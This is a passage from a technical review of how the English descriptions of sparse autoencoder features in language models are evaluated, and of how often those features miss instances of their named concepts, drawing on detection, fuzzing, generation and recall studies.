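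Predicting a feature's activation on every token takes a lot of compute. In July 2024 EleutherAI, an open-source research group, proposed two tests that take less. In *detection*, a language model is given the description and five texts, and identifies which of the texts activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, the texts come with marked tokens, and the model judges whether the marks fit the description. The detection test used 50 texts that activated the feature, five from each activation decile, and 20 random texts that didn't. The fuzzing test used only activating texts, 50 with the right tokens marked and 20 with the wrong ones. Paulo and colleagues later scored each feature on 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts.

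*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes simulation and detection as the two dominant approaches. Karvonen and colleagues use detection with random control texts for the interpretability score in SAEBench.

In *generation*, a language model reads the description and writes new texts that should activate the feature, and the score depends on how many of them do. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit a description and put each one into a sentence.

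In the earlier example, feature B fires on 400 of the 2,000 windows that contain its concept, in a collection of 1,000,000 windows. Suppose its description is "mentions of dogs".

| Test | Firing texts | Other texts | Chance that at least one is a missed instance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation (Bills and colleagues) | 5 | 5 random | 0.8% |
| Detection (EleutherAI) | 50 | 20 random, feature silent | 3.2% |
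| Detection (Paulo and colleagues) | 100 | 100 random, feature silent | 15% |
| Generation (Huang and colleagues) | None chosen | 20 written from the description | Nearly 100% |

The last row assumes that B misses generated mentions of dogs as often as natural ones.

### Random texts rarely contain the concept

Paulo and colleagues say that detection measures both the precision and the recall of a description because it includes texts on which the feature doesn't fire. The description's precision is the feature's recall, so measuring it accurately would reveal missed instances. But when the non-firing texts are chosen at random, the test greatly overestimates precision. Given B's description, a perfect judge would say that it fits all 100 firing texts and, on average, 0.16 of the 100 non-firing ones. The description's precision would be about 99.8% on the test set, but it is 20% in the whole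 collection because the description also fits the 1,600 windows that B misses. Those misses lower the balanced accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points.

Scaling the counts up to the full collection doesn't help much. In 85% of tests, the judge finds no dogs among the 100 silent texts, so B's estimated recall is 100%. If the judge finds one, the test estimates that 1% of all 999,600 silent windows, or 9,996, are missed instances, which puts B's recall just below 4%. No possible estimate is close to the true 20%. A judge who wrongly said yes to 1% of unrelated texts would make the estimates worse, adding about six false alarms for every real missed instance.

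Huang and colleagues make the same argument about simulation. They imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the description "year 2000 and 2001". If a share $q$ of texts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

$$1-(1-q)^5 \approx 5q$$

In a large body of text, $q$ is tiny, so the description will very probably get a perfect score even though the neuron misses one of the two years. Simulation scores on Boltz-1 were inflated for much the same reason.

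EleutherAI, which invented detection, calls random counterexamples "a weak signal for precision". Paulo and colleagues add that most features fire on less than 0.1% of their data, so random texts can't show whether a feature fires on every occurrence of a token or only in certain contexts.

Detection catches missed instances when the concept is common. Paulo and colleagues examined a feature in Gemma 2 9B with the description "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" and a note about formal tone. The feature fired on "is" in some sentences but not in others. Such verbs are common in random English text, and the judge marked several texts as matching the description when the feature did not fire on them, including one that ended "is better in the long run". The judge also rejected some texts on which the feature did fire. The detection score was 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

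The same feature scored 0.90 on fuzzing. In the non-firing texts, fuzzing marks arbitrary tokens, so a missed "is" lowers the description's score only if a mark falls on it. For feature B, if each window has 32 tokens, one mark and at most one word for a dog, a mark falls on a missed dog word in about one non-firing text in 20,000. Fuzzing is therefore even less likely than detection to reveal missed instances, although it seems stricter because it tests particular tokens.

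### Searching for misses on purpose

One remedy is to test the description on texts that are likely to contain the concept but don't activate the feature. EleutherAI took these from texts that activate neighbouring features, whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity with that of the feature under test. If the description fits those texts too, either it is too broad or the feature misses instances. EleutherAI put these results in an appendix because the method did not properly account for features that fire together.

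Neighbours should work well for a split like the one between lowercase and uppercase L, where both features align with the same probe. They may work less well for absorption. The feature that takes over "short" points only slightly towards the S probe, so many other features could be closer neighbours of the S feature, and a search through the nearest few might never reach "short".

Using generated text avoids having to guess which features are relevant. Huang and colleagues used such text to measure a mean recall of 0.64 for neurons. One neuron described as "days of the week", for example, fired on a sentence with "Wednesday" but not on one with "Thursday". Another, for words about colour, fired on "violet" but not "magenta". The researchers checked the generated sentences by hand and judged over 95% valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, since GPT-3.5 processes tokens rather than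 individual letters, so they used a program to check the strings in those cases.

The sample is still only as varied as the generator's writing. EleutherAI points out that a model asked for sentences with "stop" might always write "don't stop" and never "won't stop". An S feature that misses only "short" would pass unless the generator used that word. The share of generated texts that activate a feature therefore measures its recall on examples a language model tends to write, which may differ from its recall on ordinary text. Random samples represent ordinary text fairly but hardly ever contain the concept.

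### Broad descriptions or narrow features?

Researchers who study descriptions have discussed missed instances for years, but as a fault in the descriptions. Gao and colleagues use their "don't stop" feature as an example of a description that is too broad, though the feature also misses most uses of "stop". They expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become sparser and more specific. That would mean that features in larger SAEs miss more instances of the concepts people name.

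Gao and colleagues argued this from an example and did not measure it for English descriptions, because having GPT-4 simulate enough text to estimate precision was too expensive. They instead measured much simpler descriptions, which a program builds from texts that activate a feature. For each text, the program finds the shortest ending that still activates the feature at half strength or more, then checks which tokens it can replace without losing the activation. This produces short token patterns with wildcards, which a computer can match against any amount of text.

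These patterns need not be too broad. One had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so its feature fired on nearly every match but also on a lot of text the pattern didn't match. As a detector of the pattern, that feature has excellent recall and mediocre precision, the reverse of the "stop" case. Patterns for TopK SAEs had more than 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU SAEs of similar size and sparsity, and slightly lower precision, so TopK features had fewer stray firings but missed slightly more matches. How many instances a feature appears to miss thus depends partly on who or what wrote the description.

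Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a rough check on English descriptions of SAE features. They built classifiers that recognise AI-written text from these features, keeping only features whose descriptions scored well. Many of the features they kept respond to something very simple, such as the word "thorough" or an opening square bracket. The researchers asked language models to turn some of the descriptions into regular expressions, which are search patterns a computer can run, and then compared the matches with the features' activations.

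For roughly half the features, the match was almost perfect, with an F1 score of at least 99.5%. The rest showed, to varying degrees, the bias that Gao and colleagues had described. Presumably the expressions matched more text than these features fired on, so the features missed some of the text that fit their descriptions. Dugan and colleagues call the check informal and don't report how much the features missed. The check also works only for descriptions that a regular expression can capture, and a faulty expression would look just like a faulty feature. But it can be used to estimate recall because it includes every match, not just those that turn up in a random sample.

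They also describe a case that no search of existing text would reveal. Suppose a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and every "Tom" in the dataset follows "Hello". The description "Tom" would get a perfect score, and a regular expression search of the same dataset would find no missed instances, because the feature has perfect recall for "Tom" on that data. Only new text, such as "Goodbye Tom", would show that the feature also depends on "Hello".

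### When a generated text fails to activate the feature

If a language model writes "Goodbye Tom" from the description and the feature does not activate, the test does not show why. When EleutherAI tested 300 descriptions of GPT-2 features with ten generated texts each, a significant fraction of the descriptions produced no texts that activated their features. EleutherAI suggested that the generator might be weak or that the descriptions might leave out necessary context. It did not mention that a description might be accurate and the feature might miss some instances of what it described.

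He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also blame the description in *SAEExplainer*. They argue that texts written from a faithful description should reliably trigger the feature, and that if a description's texts keep failing to do so, it must be too broad, incomplete or wrong. In their example, Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features and their descriptions, described a feature in Gemma 2 9B as coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions. A text written from that description, about putting a button into an HTML template, produced an activation of zero. The model that He and colleagues trained to write descriptions instead named the Dart programming language and several of its libraries and classes. A text written from this description produced an activation of 135.5, well above the highest value recorded on Neuronpedia, 80.6.

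Blaming the description is reasonable here. A short, natural phrase, "Dart code", explains why the feature doesn't activate on HTML, and hardly anyone would call the feature a programming detector that misses almost every programming language. But the failed HTML text alone could not have shown that the description was at fault. That conclusion also depended on the narrower description succeeding.

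That success also doesn't show that the feature catches Dart code in general. The successful text was a single sentence that mentioned a Flutter file, the core library, the Zone class, async and Future. Any one of these might have activated the feature. A researcher could test this by writing ordinary Dart programs without any of them and counting how many activate the feature. If most did not, either "Dart" would be too broad a name for the feature or the feature would be missing Dart code it should catch.

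The way He and colleagues train their model makes such gaps hard to notice. For each candidate description, another model writes several texts, and the reward is the highest activation on any of them:

$$s(e) = \max_{t \in T_e} a_t$$

Here $T_e$ is the set of texts written from description $e$, and $a_t$ is the feature's activation on text $t$. One strongly activating text is enough for the full reward, however many of the others fail. The finished model is evaluated on generative accuracy, which does depend on how many texts activate the feature. Across six combinations of model and layer, it averaged between 27% and 58% for the finished model's descriptions, compared with 16% to 38% for Neuronpedia's default ones. So many texts written from a feature's description failed to activate it, even after training aimed at producing descriptions that would.

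Another of their examples shows how much a recall estimate can depend on the wording. The descriptions below all belong to one feature in Llama 3.1 8B, at successive stages of training:

| Stage | Description, in short | Generative accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial training | Naval ships and their specifications | 0% |
| First round of feedback | Shipbuilding and naval history, especially ship classes and their fates | 80% |
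| Second round of feedback | Shipbuilding and commissioning, especially in the Royal Navy, including cancelled ships | 100% |

The feature's measured recall rose from zero to perfect, although the feature didn't change, because the new description fit it better. The last description is probably an improvement, since it is still a topic a person could recognise. But a researcher who rewrites the description after every failure will never find a feature at fault.

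Testing rival descriptions on texts where their predictions differ helps. In Huang and colleagues' example, "Thursday" opened its sentence, while "Wednesday" came in the middle. Putting every day of the week in both positions would show whether the neuron responds to the day or the position. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) automates this kind of experiment with an agent that proposes competing descriptions and tests them on targeted prompts. More exact wording also reduces disagreement about what counts as an instance. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free English with a structured language and got descriptions that were just as accurate, but shorter and more consistent.

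### Do the scores agree with one another?

These tests agree only partly, even when they score the same descriptions. Paulo and colleagues compared the tests' scores for 800 descriptions of features in Gemma 2 9B. Simulation had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing but only 0.44 with detection, while fuzzing and detection correlated at 0.73. Simulation and fuzzing both depend on picking the right token, whereas detection depends on picking the right text. People's ratings of 81 descriptions correlated best with fuzzing, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. This is decent evidence that fuzzing tracks what people look for in a description, but it isn't evidence about missed instances, because the raters judged how well each description fitted particular texts and did not look for others.

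The agreement disappeared when Huang and colleagues deliberately searched for errors. Among 300 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1 on the researchers' own test sentences. Such a narrow range of scores would weaken any correlation, but within it, a higher simulation score didn't help predict which descriptions would do well on these sentences.

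Scores also change with the texts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variation in automated scores. Chen had one commercial model simulate 49 GPT-2 features, first on short snippets cut around their strongest activations and then on longer stretches of natural text. Of the 49 features, 44 scored higher on the snippets. The ranking changed less, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of scores. On natural text the average score was 0.33 with the right descriptions and 0.01 with shuffled ones, so the model was using the descriptions. A score can therefore depend on the description and still be a poor measure of how often the feature misses the concept.

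Karvonen and colleagues say that automated interpretability scores often fail to distinguish one SAE design from another. The designs in their benchmark do differ on absorption, which they measure separately using first-letter labels. A detection score that uses random control texts probably would not reflect that difference.

The evidence from vision is even less encouraging. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted simulation to images by dividing each picture into a four-by-four grid and having a model caption every square. A language model read the captions and activations for five strongly activating images and described what the feature responded to. It then predicted the activations in five other strongly activating images and five random ones. Across 27 combinations of dataset, image model and SAE, the average simulation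 score did not appear to correlate with the MonoSemanticity score, which is based on how similar the images that activate a feature are. Neither score correlated strongly with the other standard measures.

The comparison used one average per combination, so it doesn't show whether the two scores agree about individual features. The SAEs were also unusual, with about half of all features active at once in the simplest design. And neither score would reveal many missed instances of a rare concept, so even perfect agreement between them wouldn't show how good recall was.

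Chiaburu and colleagues also gave the task to 16 people, using two features that the language model had described as "branches" and "water". Over 14 images, the people's scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62, though with so few images the true figure could plausibly be between 0.13 and 0.87. On six other images the feature did not activate at all, and the language model correctly identified four of these. The other two count as its mistakes, but they might equally be pictures containing a branch or some water that the feature missed. Someone would have to look at the pictures to find out.

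## How often do coherent features miss their concept?

Two research teams have searched directly for instances that features miss, and they got very different results. At Anthropic, Turner, Jermyn and Batson searched ordinary text for three named concepts and found that a well-known feature for each concept did not fire on most instances. Tian and colleagues had a language model write new passages like those a feature fires on, and most features fired on most of the new passages. Much of the difference comes from what each team counted as an instance.

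### Searching ordinary text for a concept

Templeton and colleagues illustrated their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet with four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. In July 2024, Turner and colleagues set out to measure the recall of all four. They gave Claude a snippet of text and a phrase naming a concept, such as "Monuments and popular tourist destinations". Claude reasoned in writing about how often the snippet mentioned the concept and how central the concept was, then rated the snippet's relevance from 0 to 10.

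Claude only has to recognise the concept in existing text, so the test does not depend on how varied a model's own writing is. The researchers first tried this method on snippets where the features fired. Ratings from different versions of Claude mostly agreed with one another and with human spot checks.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for each concept. The team ran Claude 3 Sonnet on each snippet within a context of 2,048 tokens, and counted a feature as firing if it was active on any token of the snippet. Even under this generous rule, the features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions usually did not fire on snippets that contained their concept, including those that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated as highly relevant. One passage rated 10 for neuroscience explained which molecules stop axons from growing through a scar in the central nervous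 system, but the brain feature did not fire on any of its tokens. The transit feature did not fire on a discussion of ring roads and tunnel-boring machines, nor did the tourism feature on a description of Angkor Wat.

The sample contained too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to test the fourth feature. In a sample of this size, a concept that occurs in one snippet in 500 should appear about 320 times, but one that occurs in one snippet in 50,000 should appear about three times, which is far too few to estimate recall. Claude has to rate the whole sample to find the few relevant snippets, so the method becomes inefficient for the narrow concepts that large SAEs are supposed to capture.

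Turner and colleagues also checked whether some other feature did better. For every feature in the dictionary, they counted the snippets rated at least 9 on which it fired. The published features ranked in the top 0.1% to 10%. In a dictionary of a million features, even the top 0.1% contains a thousand, so many other features may have fired on more of these snippets.

The most responsive feature for brain sciences seemed to fire on descriptions of experimental methods in human-subject studies, which are not always about the brain. The team could not work out what the most responsive feature for transit infrastructure did, and labelled it "unknown". Tourism had the best result. Its most responsive feature fires on accounts of the history of tourist attractions. It fired in every snippet rated at least 9, but missed some when the team lowered that cutoff.

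A high rank on this list means little unless the feature is also precise. A feature for commas would fire in nearly every 128-token snippet, so it would have excellent recall for neuroscience but would not help find snippets about it. Turner and colleagues also plotted the precision of the most responsive features, and report that it was sometimes lower than that of the published features.

Some of the three published features' misses may come from the phrases used to describe them. "Transit infrastructure" covers road tunnels, but someone who had read only the feature's strongest examples might have picked a narrower name. The team also checked which of the 50 most responsive features fired on which top-rated snippets, and the snippets fell into visibly different types. Each phrase therefore probably covers several kinds of text that Claude 3 Sonnet represents differently. The wording is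 a less likely explanation for the miss on the axon passage, since hardly anyone would exclude that passage from brain science. However, these results cover only three features, which were picked as illustrations, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the post like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

### Asking for more of the same

Tian and colleagues wanted a method that would work for thousands of features and would not depend on anyone's choice of phrase. For each feature, they did the following:

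1. Run 2 million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 passages on which the feature fires. Ten are the strongest, and the other five are a random sample weighted towards strong firings.
2. Cut each passage down to the firing token with ten tokens on either side.
3. Show all 15 to GPT-4.1-mini, with the firing tokens marked, and ask for new passages. The prompt tells it to keep whatever the examples have in common and to vary only what varies among them.
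4. Run ten of the new passages through the model and the SAE. The feature's recall is the share on which it fires.

Their main analysis used an SAE from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about a million features and an L0 of 107. They sampled 10,000 features, and 2,061 passed the two filters described below. Most of these had high recall, but scores ranged down to zero.

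To find out whether readable features also have good recall, they scored all 2,061 features with SAEBench's detection test. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on the test, 82 (6%) had a recall of 0.5 or less, and 23 (under 2%) had a recall of 0.2 or less.

With only ten passages per feature, some of this is noise. If all 1,347 features had a true recall of 0.8, about 44 would score 0.5 or less by chance, assuming that the ten passages succeed or fail independently. So the 82 probably include a fair number of features whose recall is only mediocre. Chance is unlikely to explain the 23 that scored 0.2 or less, because a feature with a true recall of 0.8 would score that low only about once in ten thousand times.

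Besides bad luck, a fault shared by the test passages could also lower recall, since a single request produces all ten. Eight of the readable features had a recall of exactly zero. For three of these, the generator put the word that should have triggered the feature at the very start of the passage, and Tian and colleagues suspect that this caused the misses. A language model reads from left to right, so it has no context for the first word. About 30% of all the generated passages had five or fewer tokens before the intended trigger. Most of them still activated their features, but they failed more often than passages with more text before the trigger.

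Recall had a correlation of 0.24 with the detection score, so readable features tend to have somewhat better recall. Recall was almost unrelated to how often a feature fires (−0.06) or to how closely its decoder direction resembles another feature's (0.06). Tian and colleagues also looked at features with high recall but low detection scores. Most seemed readable to them, which suggests that errors in the detection test weaken the 0.24 correlation.

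### Did the failing passages really contain the concept?

Human ratings help test whether features failed to activate because GPT-4.1-mini had misunderstood the examples. The raters found 79% of the 62 failing passages indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the 24 real ones, and judged only one of the 62 unrelated. They also rated all 16 passages written for a different feature as unrelated or only weakly related, so they were not simply approving everything.

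This is good evidence that the generator mostly worked. But the samples are small, and the four-point gap has a standard error of about nine points, so failing passages could still be noticeably worse than real examples. At least one of the paper's authors helped with the rating, but did not know which category each sample belonged to.

A deeper limit is that the raters could judge only by what a person can see. A feature might fire on "resource" only in some grammatical setting that neither the raters nor GPT-4.1-mini noticed. A new passage without that setting would look just like the examples to them, even though the feature should not fire on it. The check therefore cannot prove that these features are faulty, but it does show that a careful reader of the examples would have expected them to fire. A judge in an intruder test is in much the same position as that reader.

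Copying could have pushed the scores the other way, because the features would have fired too easily on long phrases that GPT-4.1-mini copied from the examples. To check for this, Tian and colleagues measured the longest run of tokens that two texts share, counting only runs that end at the firing token. A new passage shared a run of at least five tokens with an example 3.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for two real examples and 4.3% for two new passages. The generator was therefore a little repetitive but did not copy much from the examples.

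### What the filters remove

The 2,061 features are not a random sample of the dictionary. A feature had to fire often enough to supply 15 passages from 2 million tokens, or roughly once every 130,000 tokens. It also had to keep firing on at least 90% of its examples after Tian and colleagues cut them to about 21 tokens. A feature that needs a paragraph of context fails the second requirement, regardless of its recall on full-length text.

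The second filter is sensible, because a feature that does not activate on its own shortened examples will probably not activate on new short passages either, and that would be little evidence about its recall. But in Gemma Scope the filter excluded 51% of the features at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of one million.

Filtering also raised average recall from 0.83 to 0.98 across 112 smaller SAEs from SAEBench. The filter excluded about 36% of features, so the excluded ones must have averaged roughly 0.55. Presumably some of them have poor recall and others only need more context than the test gives them, but the averages don't show how many of each there are. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may favour simpler features. Their 6% is best read as the share of frequent, readable features with short triggers that miss at least half of their close lookalikes. Nobody has measured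 recall for most features in a wide SAE.

### Do wider SAEs have lower recall?

Tian and colleagues ran the same procedure on 29 Gemma Scope SAEs. Average recall was between 0.92 and 0.94 at a width of 65,000, depending on the SAE's L0, and between 0.85 and 0.87 at a width of one million. The average miss rate therefore roughly doubled, from about 7% to about 14%.

The filters are unlikely to have caused this decline. They remove a larger share of the features in wider SAEs, and the features they remove tend to do worse on the test, so they should hide part of the decline. The decline also appeared with other filter cutoffs and after reweighting to give every SAE the same mix of rare and common features. Tian and colleagues also report a decline with width in all seven kinds of SAE in SAEBench. In those smaller SAEs, however, most of the decline seems to be among the features that the filter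 removes. For Gemma 2 2B, average recall before filtering fell from 0.92 at a width of 4,000 to about 0.83 at 65,000, but after filtering it stayed close to 0.98.

Absorption and splitting would both predict a decline, since a wider dictionary has more specific features that can take over cases from general ones. But the lookalike test should mostly miss splitting, because a feature for lowercase L would pass as complete. Tian and colleagues did not check which other features fired on the failing passages, so the cause of the trend remains open.

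They also found that at any given width, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher recall. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found nearly the reverse. They studied TopK SAEs on GPT-2, which keep only the *k* highest-scoring features. Instead of asking for new passages on the same theme, they had GPT-4o paraphrase a text and checked whether the features active on the original were still active. They varied width and *k* separately and looked at features that fire fairly rarely:

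| | Lowest setting | Middle | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *k* (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising *k* lowered recall by almost 15 points, while quadrupling the width hardly changed it. The proposed explanation is that at a higher *k*, the scores on either side of the cutoff are closer together, so a small change in wording can push a feature below the cutoff. Features nearest the cutoff dropped out in 94% of cases, and those furthest above it in 0.6%. Weak firings are therefore the most likely to drop out, and a larger *k* adds more of them.

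The two results may not conflict as much as they seem. Tian and colleagues take most of their examples from a feature's strongest firings, so the feature should fire well above any cutoff on those passages. Huang, Jiang and colleagues count every firing, however weak. They also average the model's activations over all the tokens of a text before running the SAE, although the SAE was trained on single tokens, so their figures are hard to compare with those of other studies. The figures also depend heavily on the texts. For the same SAEs at the largest width and *k*, recall was 0.585 on a set of 148 paraphrase pairs and 0.467 on a set of 1,712.

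The "rare" features in this study are active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, which is still more often than feature A from the earlier example, at 0.2%. About three quarters of the SAE's working features fired too rarely for the comparison, so this study, like that of Tian and colleagues, leaves out most of the dictionary.

### Why the two pictures differ

Anthropic's three features missed most of their concept, while the average Gemma Scope feature in the widest SAEs missed about one passage in seven. The two methods differ in almost every respect that matters:

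| | Turner and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test texts | Existing snippets that Claude rated as relevant | New passages by GPT-4.1-mini |
| What makes a text an instance | It fits a short phrase | It resembles 15 firing examples |
| Context | 2,048 tokens | One short passage |
| Features | Three published illustrations | Frequent features that fire on short excerpts |
| Result | Silent on most instances | Fired on most instances |

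The second row probably matters most. Suppose that writing about brain science comes in five equally common kinds, and that a feature fires on 90% of one kind and on none of the others. Its 15 examples all come from that one kind, and so will any passages that imitate them. The lookalike method gives a recall of about 90%, and the search through ordinary text gives 18%. Both figures are correct, but they use different reference concepts, as they did for the feature that fires on lowercase L.

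The filters also widen the gap. Tian and colleagues keep features that respond to something visible within a few words, and such features are easy to imitate. A feature for a broad topic might need more context, in which case the second filter would discard it before anyone measured its recall.

A smaller test, *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), suggests that features can miss much of a named concept even when the concept is simple. AI agents run their own experiments to find the SAE feature for a given concept, such as Portuguese, and their choices are then tested on eight new sentences that contain the concept and twelve controls. Features that had looked promising on an agent's own test sentences often failed on the new ones, and the feature that Google's Gemini submitted for Portuguese missed several of the Portuguese texts. *SAEScientist-Bench* attributes these failures to agents picking features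 for narrow cues in the wording and taking them for features of the whole language. Eight sentences are too few for a good estimate of recall, but intruder tests also make it easy to mistake a narrow feature for a broad one.

### Adding an adjective

Someone who finds a feature that fires on "shovel" will probably expect it to fire on "yellow shovel" too. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this expectation for whole sets of features in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They put a noun into the sentence "This is a ___." and recorded every feature active on the noun. Then they added up to five adjectives in front of the noun, one at a time, and checked its active features again. They did this for 200 sequences, in language models from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 3 27B.

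Typically, between 20% and 60% of the features active on the bare noun stopped activating when adjectives were added. The share rose with the number of adjectives and usually with depth in the model, and the first adjective had the largest effect. In deeper layers, about half of the features stopped activating after one adjective.

The experiment measures how much the set of active features changes, so it does not show that half of all shovel features miss yellow shovels. Calculating recall would require a concept for each feature, and Bolik and colleagues did not establish what each lost feature stood for. Some of them should stop firing. For example, a feature for nouns that come straight after "a" should not fire in "a yellow shovel". In a TopK SAE, the number of active features also cannot grow, so any feature that starts firing because of "yellow" has to displace another.

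The result still shows the risk of interpreting a feature from a few examples. The lost features scored only slightly lower on readability than the ones that stayed active, with overlapping error bars, so the loss was not confined to unreadable features. Someone who labelled such a feature from bare nouns could easily have chosen a label that also covered the longer phrases.

Bolik and colleagues looked for a single cause of the losses but did not find one. One possible cause is absorption, in which a feature for yellow things, for example, might take over from a more general one. They doubt that it is the main cause, because losses were similar in Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption by design, and in other SAEs. But all the Matryoshka SAEs were for Gemma 3 models and all the others were for different model families, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of SAE type. They also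 considered interference, in which adding one direction to the activation suppresses a feature that points partly the opposite way. Adding random feature directions to the noun's activation silenced a similar share of features in some layers, but did not reproduce the rise in losses with depth.

Changing the text around a concept can change feature activations even when the concept's own wording stays the same. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, took 1,000 prompts and either edited their wording and punctuation slightly or surrounded them with irrelevant context or formatting. In all 27 SAEs they tested, the added surroundings changed feature activations more than the small edits did. The affected features also tended to shift in the same direction under new variants of the same change. Mei and Ma didn't measure whether features stopped activating,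 so this is not a recall figure either, but it suggests that recall on short, isolated passages may not hold when the same words appear in a long document.

A feature that stops firing after a rewording may not have missed its concept. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* allows that some features may encode details of wording that a paraphrase removes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), says more generally that a test should hold fixed whatever the feature is supposed to track. If a paraphrase turns "short" into "brief", a feature for words that start with S should stop firing. A paraphrase test would count that as a failure, although the feature's recall for its own concept is unaffected. The survey also cautions that, because of absorption, the model may still have the information when a feature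 doesn't fire.

### Intruder scores and recall have not met

No study seems to have compared intruder scores with measured recall for the same features of a language model. Paulo and Belrose report intruder scores for SmolLM2 but not recall. Tian and colleagues measure recall for Gemma 2 and Pythia, but they judge readability by detection. Jedryszek and Crook used an intruder test, but on features of a protein model. *SynthSAEBench* measures recall exactly, but its activations are artificial, so there is no text to show a judge.

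Detection is a reasonable substitute for the missing comparison, because it also compares texts where a feature fires with random texts. The correlation of 0.24 suggests that intruder scores would rise slightly with recall, and that a small share of high-scoring features would fail to fire on most texts that closely resemble the ones they fire on. This is a guess from a related test, and it applies only to the kind of feature that passes the filters.

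The experiment would be cheap. If about 6% of high-scoring features have poor recall, a sample of about 560 would estimate that share with a standard error of one percentage point. At half a cent per trial and 100 trials per feature, the intruder tests would cost about $280. Measuring recall would take more than ten passages per feature, because ten leave a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, but short passages are also cheap to generate.

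Choosing what to measure recall against is harder. Testing a feature on passages that resemble its examples would show whether it fires reliably on that kind of text. To test the conclusion people actually draw from an intruder test, the experimenter could ask each judge to name what the four firing examples have in common, then search ordinary text for it and check how often the feature fires there.

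## Can groups of features or different training close the gaps?

When several features split a concept, as the lowercase and uppercase L features do, researchers can treat them as a group that fires whenever any member fires. Adding a member can raise the group's recall and never lowers it, but the group also includes every member's false firings. Researchers can instead train the SAE differently so that single features have fewer gaps. Both approaches help, but neither has matched linear probes on the benchmarks that compare them.

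### How false firings add up

How much precision a group of features loses depends on how its members overlap. Suppose a concept has 100 instances, and five features each have a precision of 80%. Together they fire on every instance, and no two fire falsely on the same input.

| | Members divide the concept | Members catch mostly the same instances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct firings per member | 20 | 80 |
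| False firings per member | 5 | 20 |
| Correct firings of the group | 100 | 100 |
| False firings of the group | 25 | 100 |
| Group recall | 100% | 100% |
| Group precision | 80% | 50% |

In the second column, the correct firings mostly coincide while the false ones pile up.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a result close to the second column. The researchers trained a small transformer to play a game in which it sorts shapes into four buckets. A hidden rule determines which bucket accepts which shape, and the agent has to work out which of two rules applies from its accepted and rejected moves. The researchers then trained an SAE on the agent's activations when it chooses a move. The record of each game shows which shape and bucket the agent chose, so they could label every decision without using the SAE.

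For each shape and each bucket, they grouped all the features whose precision reached a threshold, then measured the group's recall on 10,000 held-out decisions. A higher threshold leaves fewer members, so recall can only fall as the threshold rises. They tried thresholds from 0.30 to 0.98:

| | Average recall over all thresholds | Recall at 0.8 | Group precision at 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
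| Four shapes | 0.824 | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.513 |

The bucket groups kept essentially full recall even at strict thresholds. But at a threshold of 0.8, only about half of their firings were correct, although every member was right at least 80% of the time. A member that precise adds at most one false firing for every four correct ones, so at least one bucket's group must have had four or more members that largely duplicated one another. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that combining features this way can hide redundancy.

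This was also an easy case for an SAE, because its features were trained to predict the agent's choice of action as well as to reconstruct its activations, and the bucket is part of that action.

### Choosing a group one member at a time

Klotz and colleagues have a method for avoiding redundant members, which they call *Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit*. It treats each feature as simply on or off, and builds a group for one labelled concept as follows:

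1. Start with an empty group and a list of all the concept's instances, none of them covered yet.
2. Score every feature by how well its firings match the uncovered instances, and pick the best one.
3. Check whether adding this feature raises the group's F1 score for the whole concept. If it doesn't, leave the feature out and stop.
4. Otherwise keep the feature, cross off the instances it catches, and go back to step 2 until the group reaches its maximum size.

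The score in step 2 is a weighted version of F1. For a feature with precision $P$ and recall $R$, it is

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary F1 score, and smaller values give precision more weight. Klotz and colleagues recommend 0.5.

Take 30 invented photographs, ten of which show dogs: five pugs, four labradors and a poodle. Four features are available:

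| Feature | Dog photographs | Other photographs | $F_1$ | $F_{0.5}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pets | 9 (all but the poodle) | 5 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Pugs | 5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Pug faces | 4 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Labradors | 4 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

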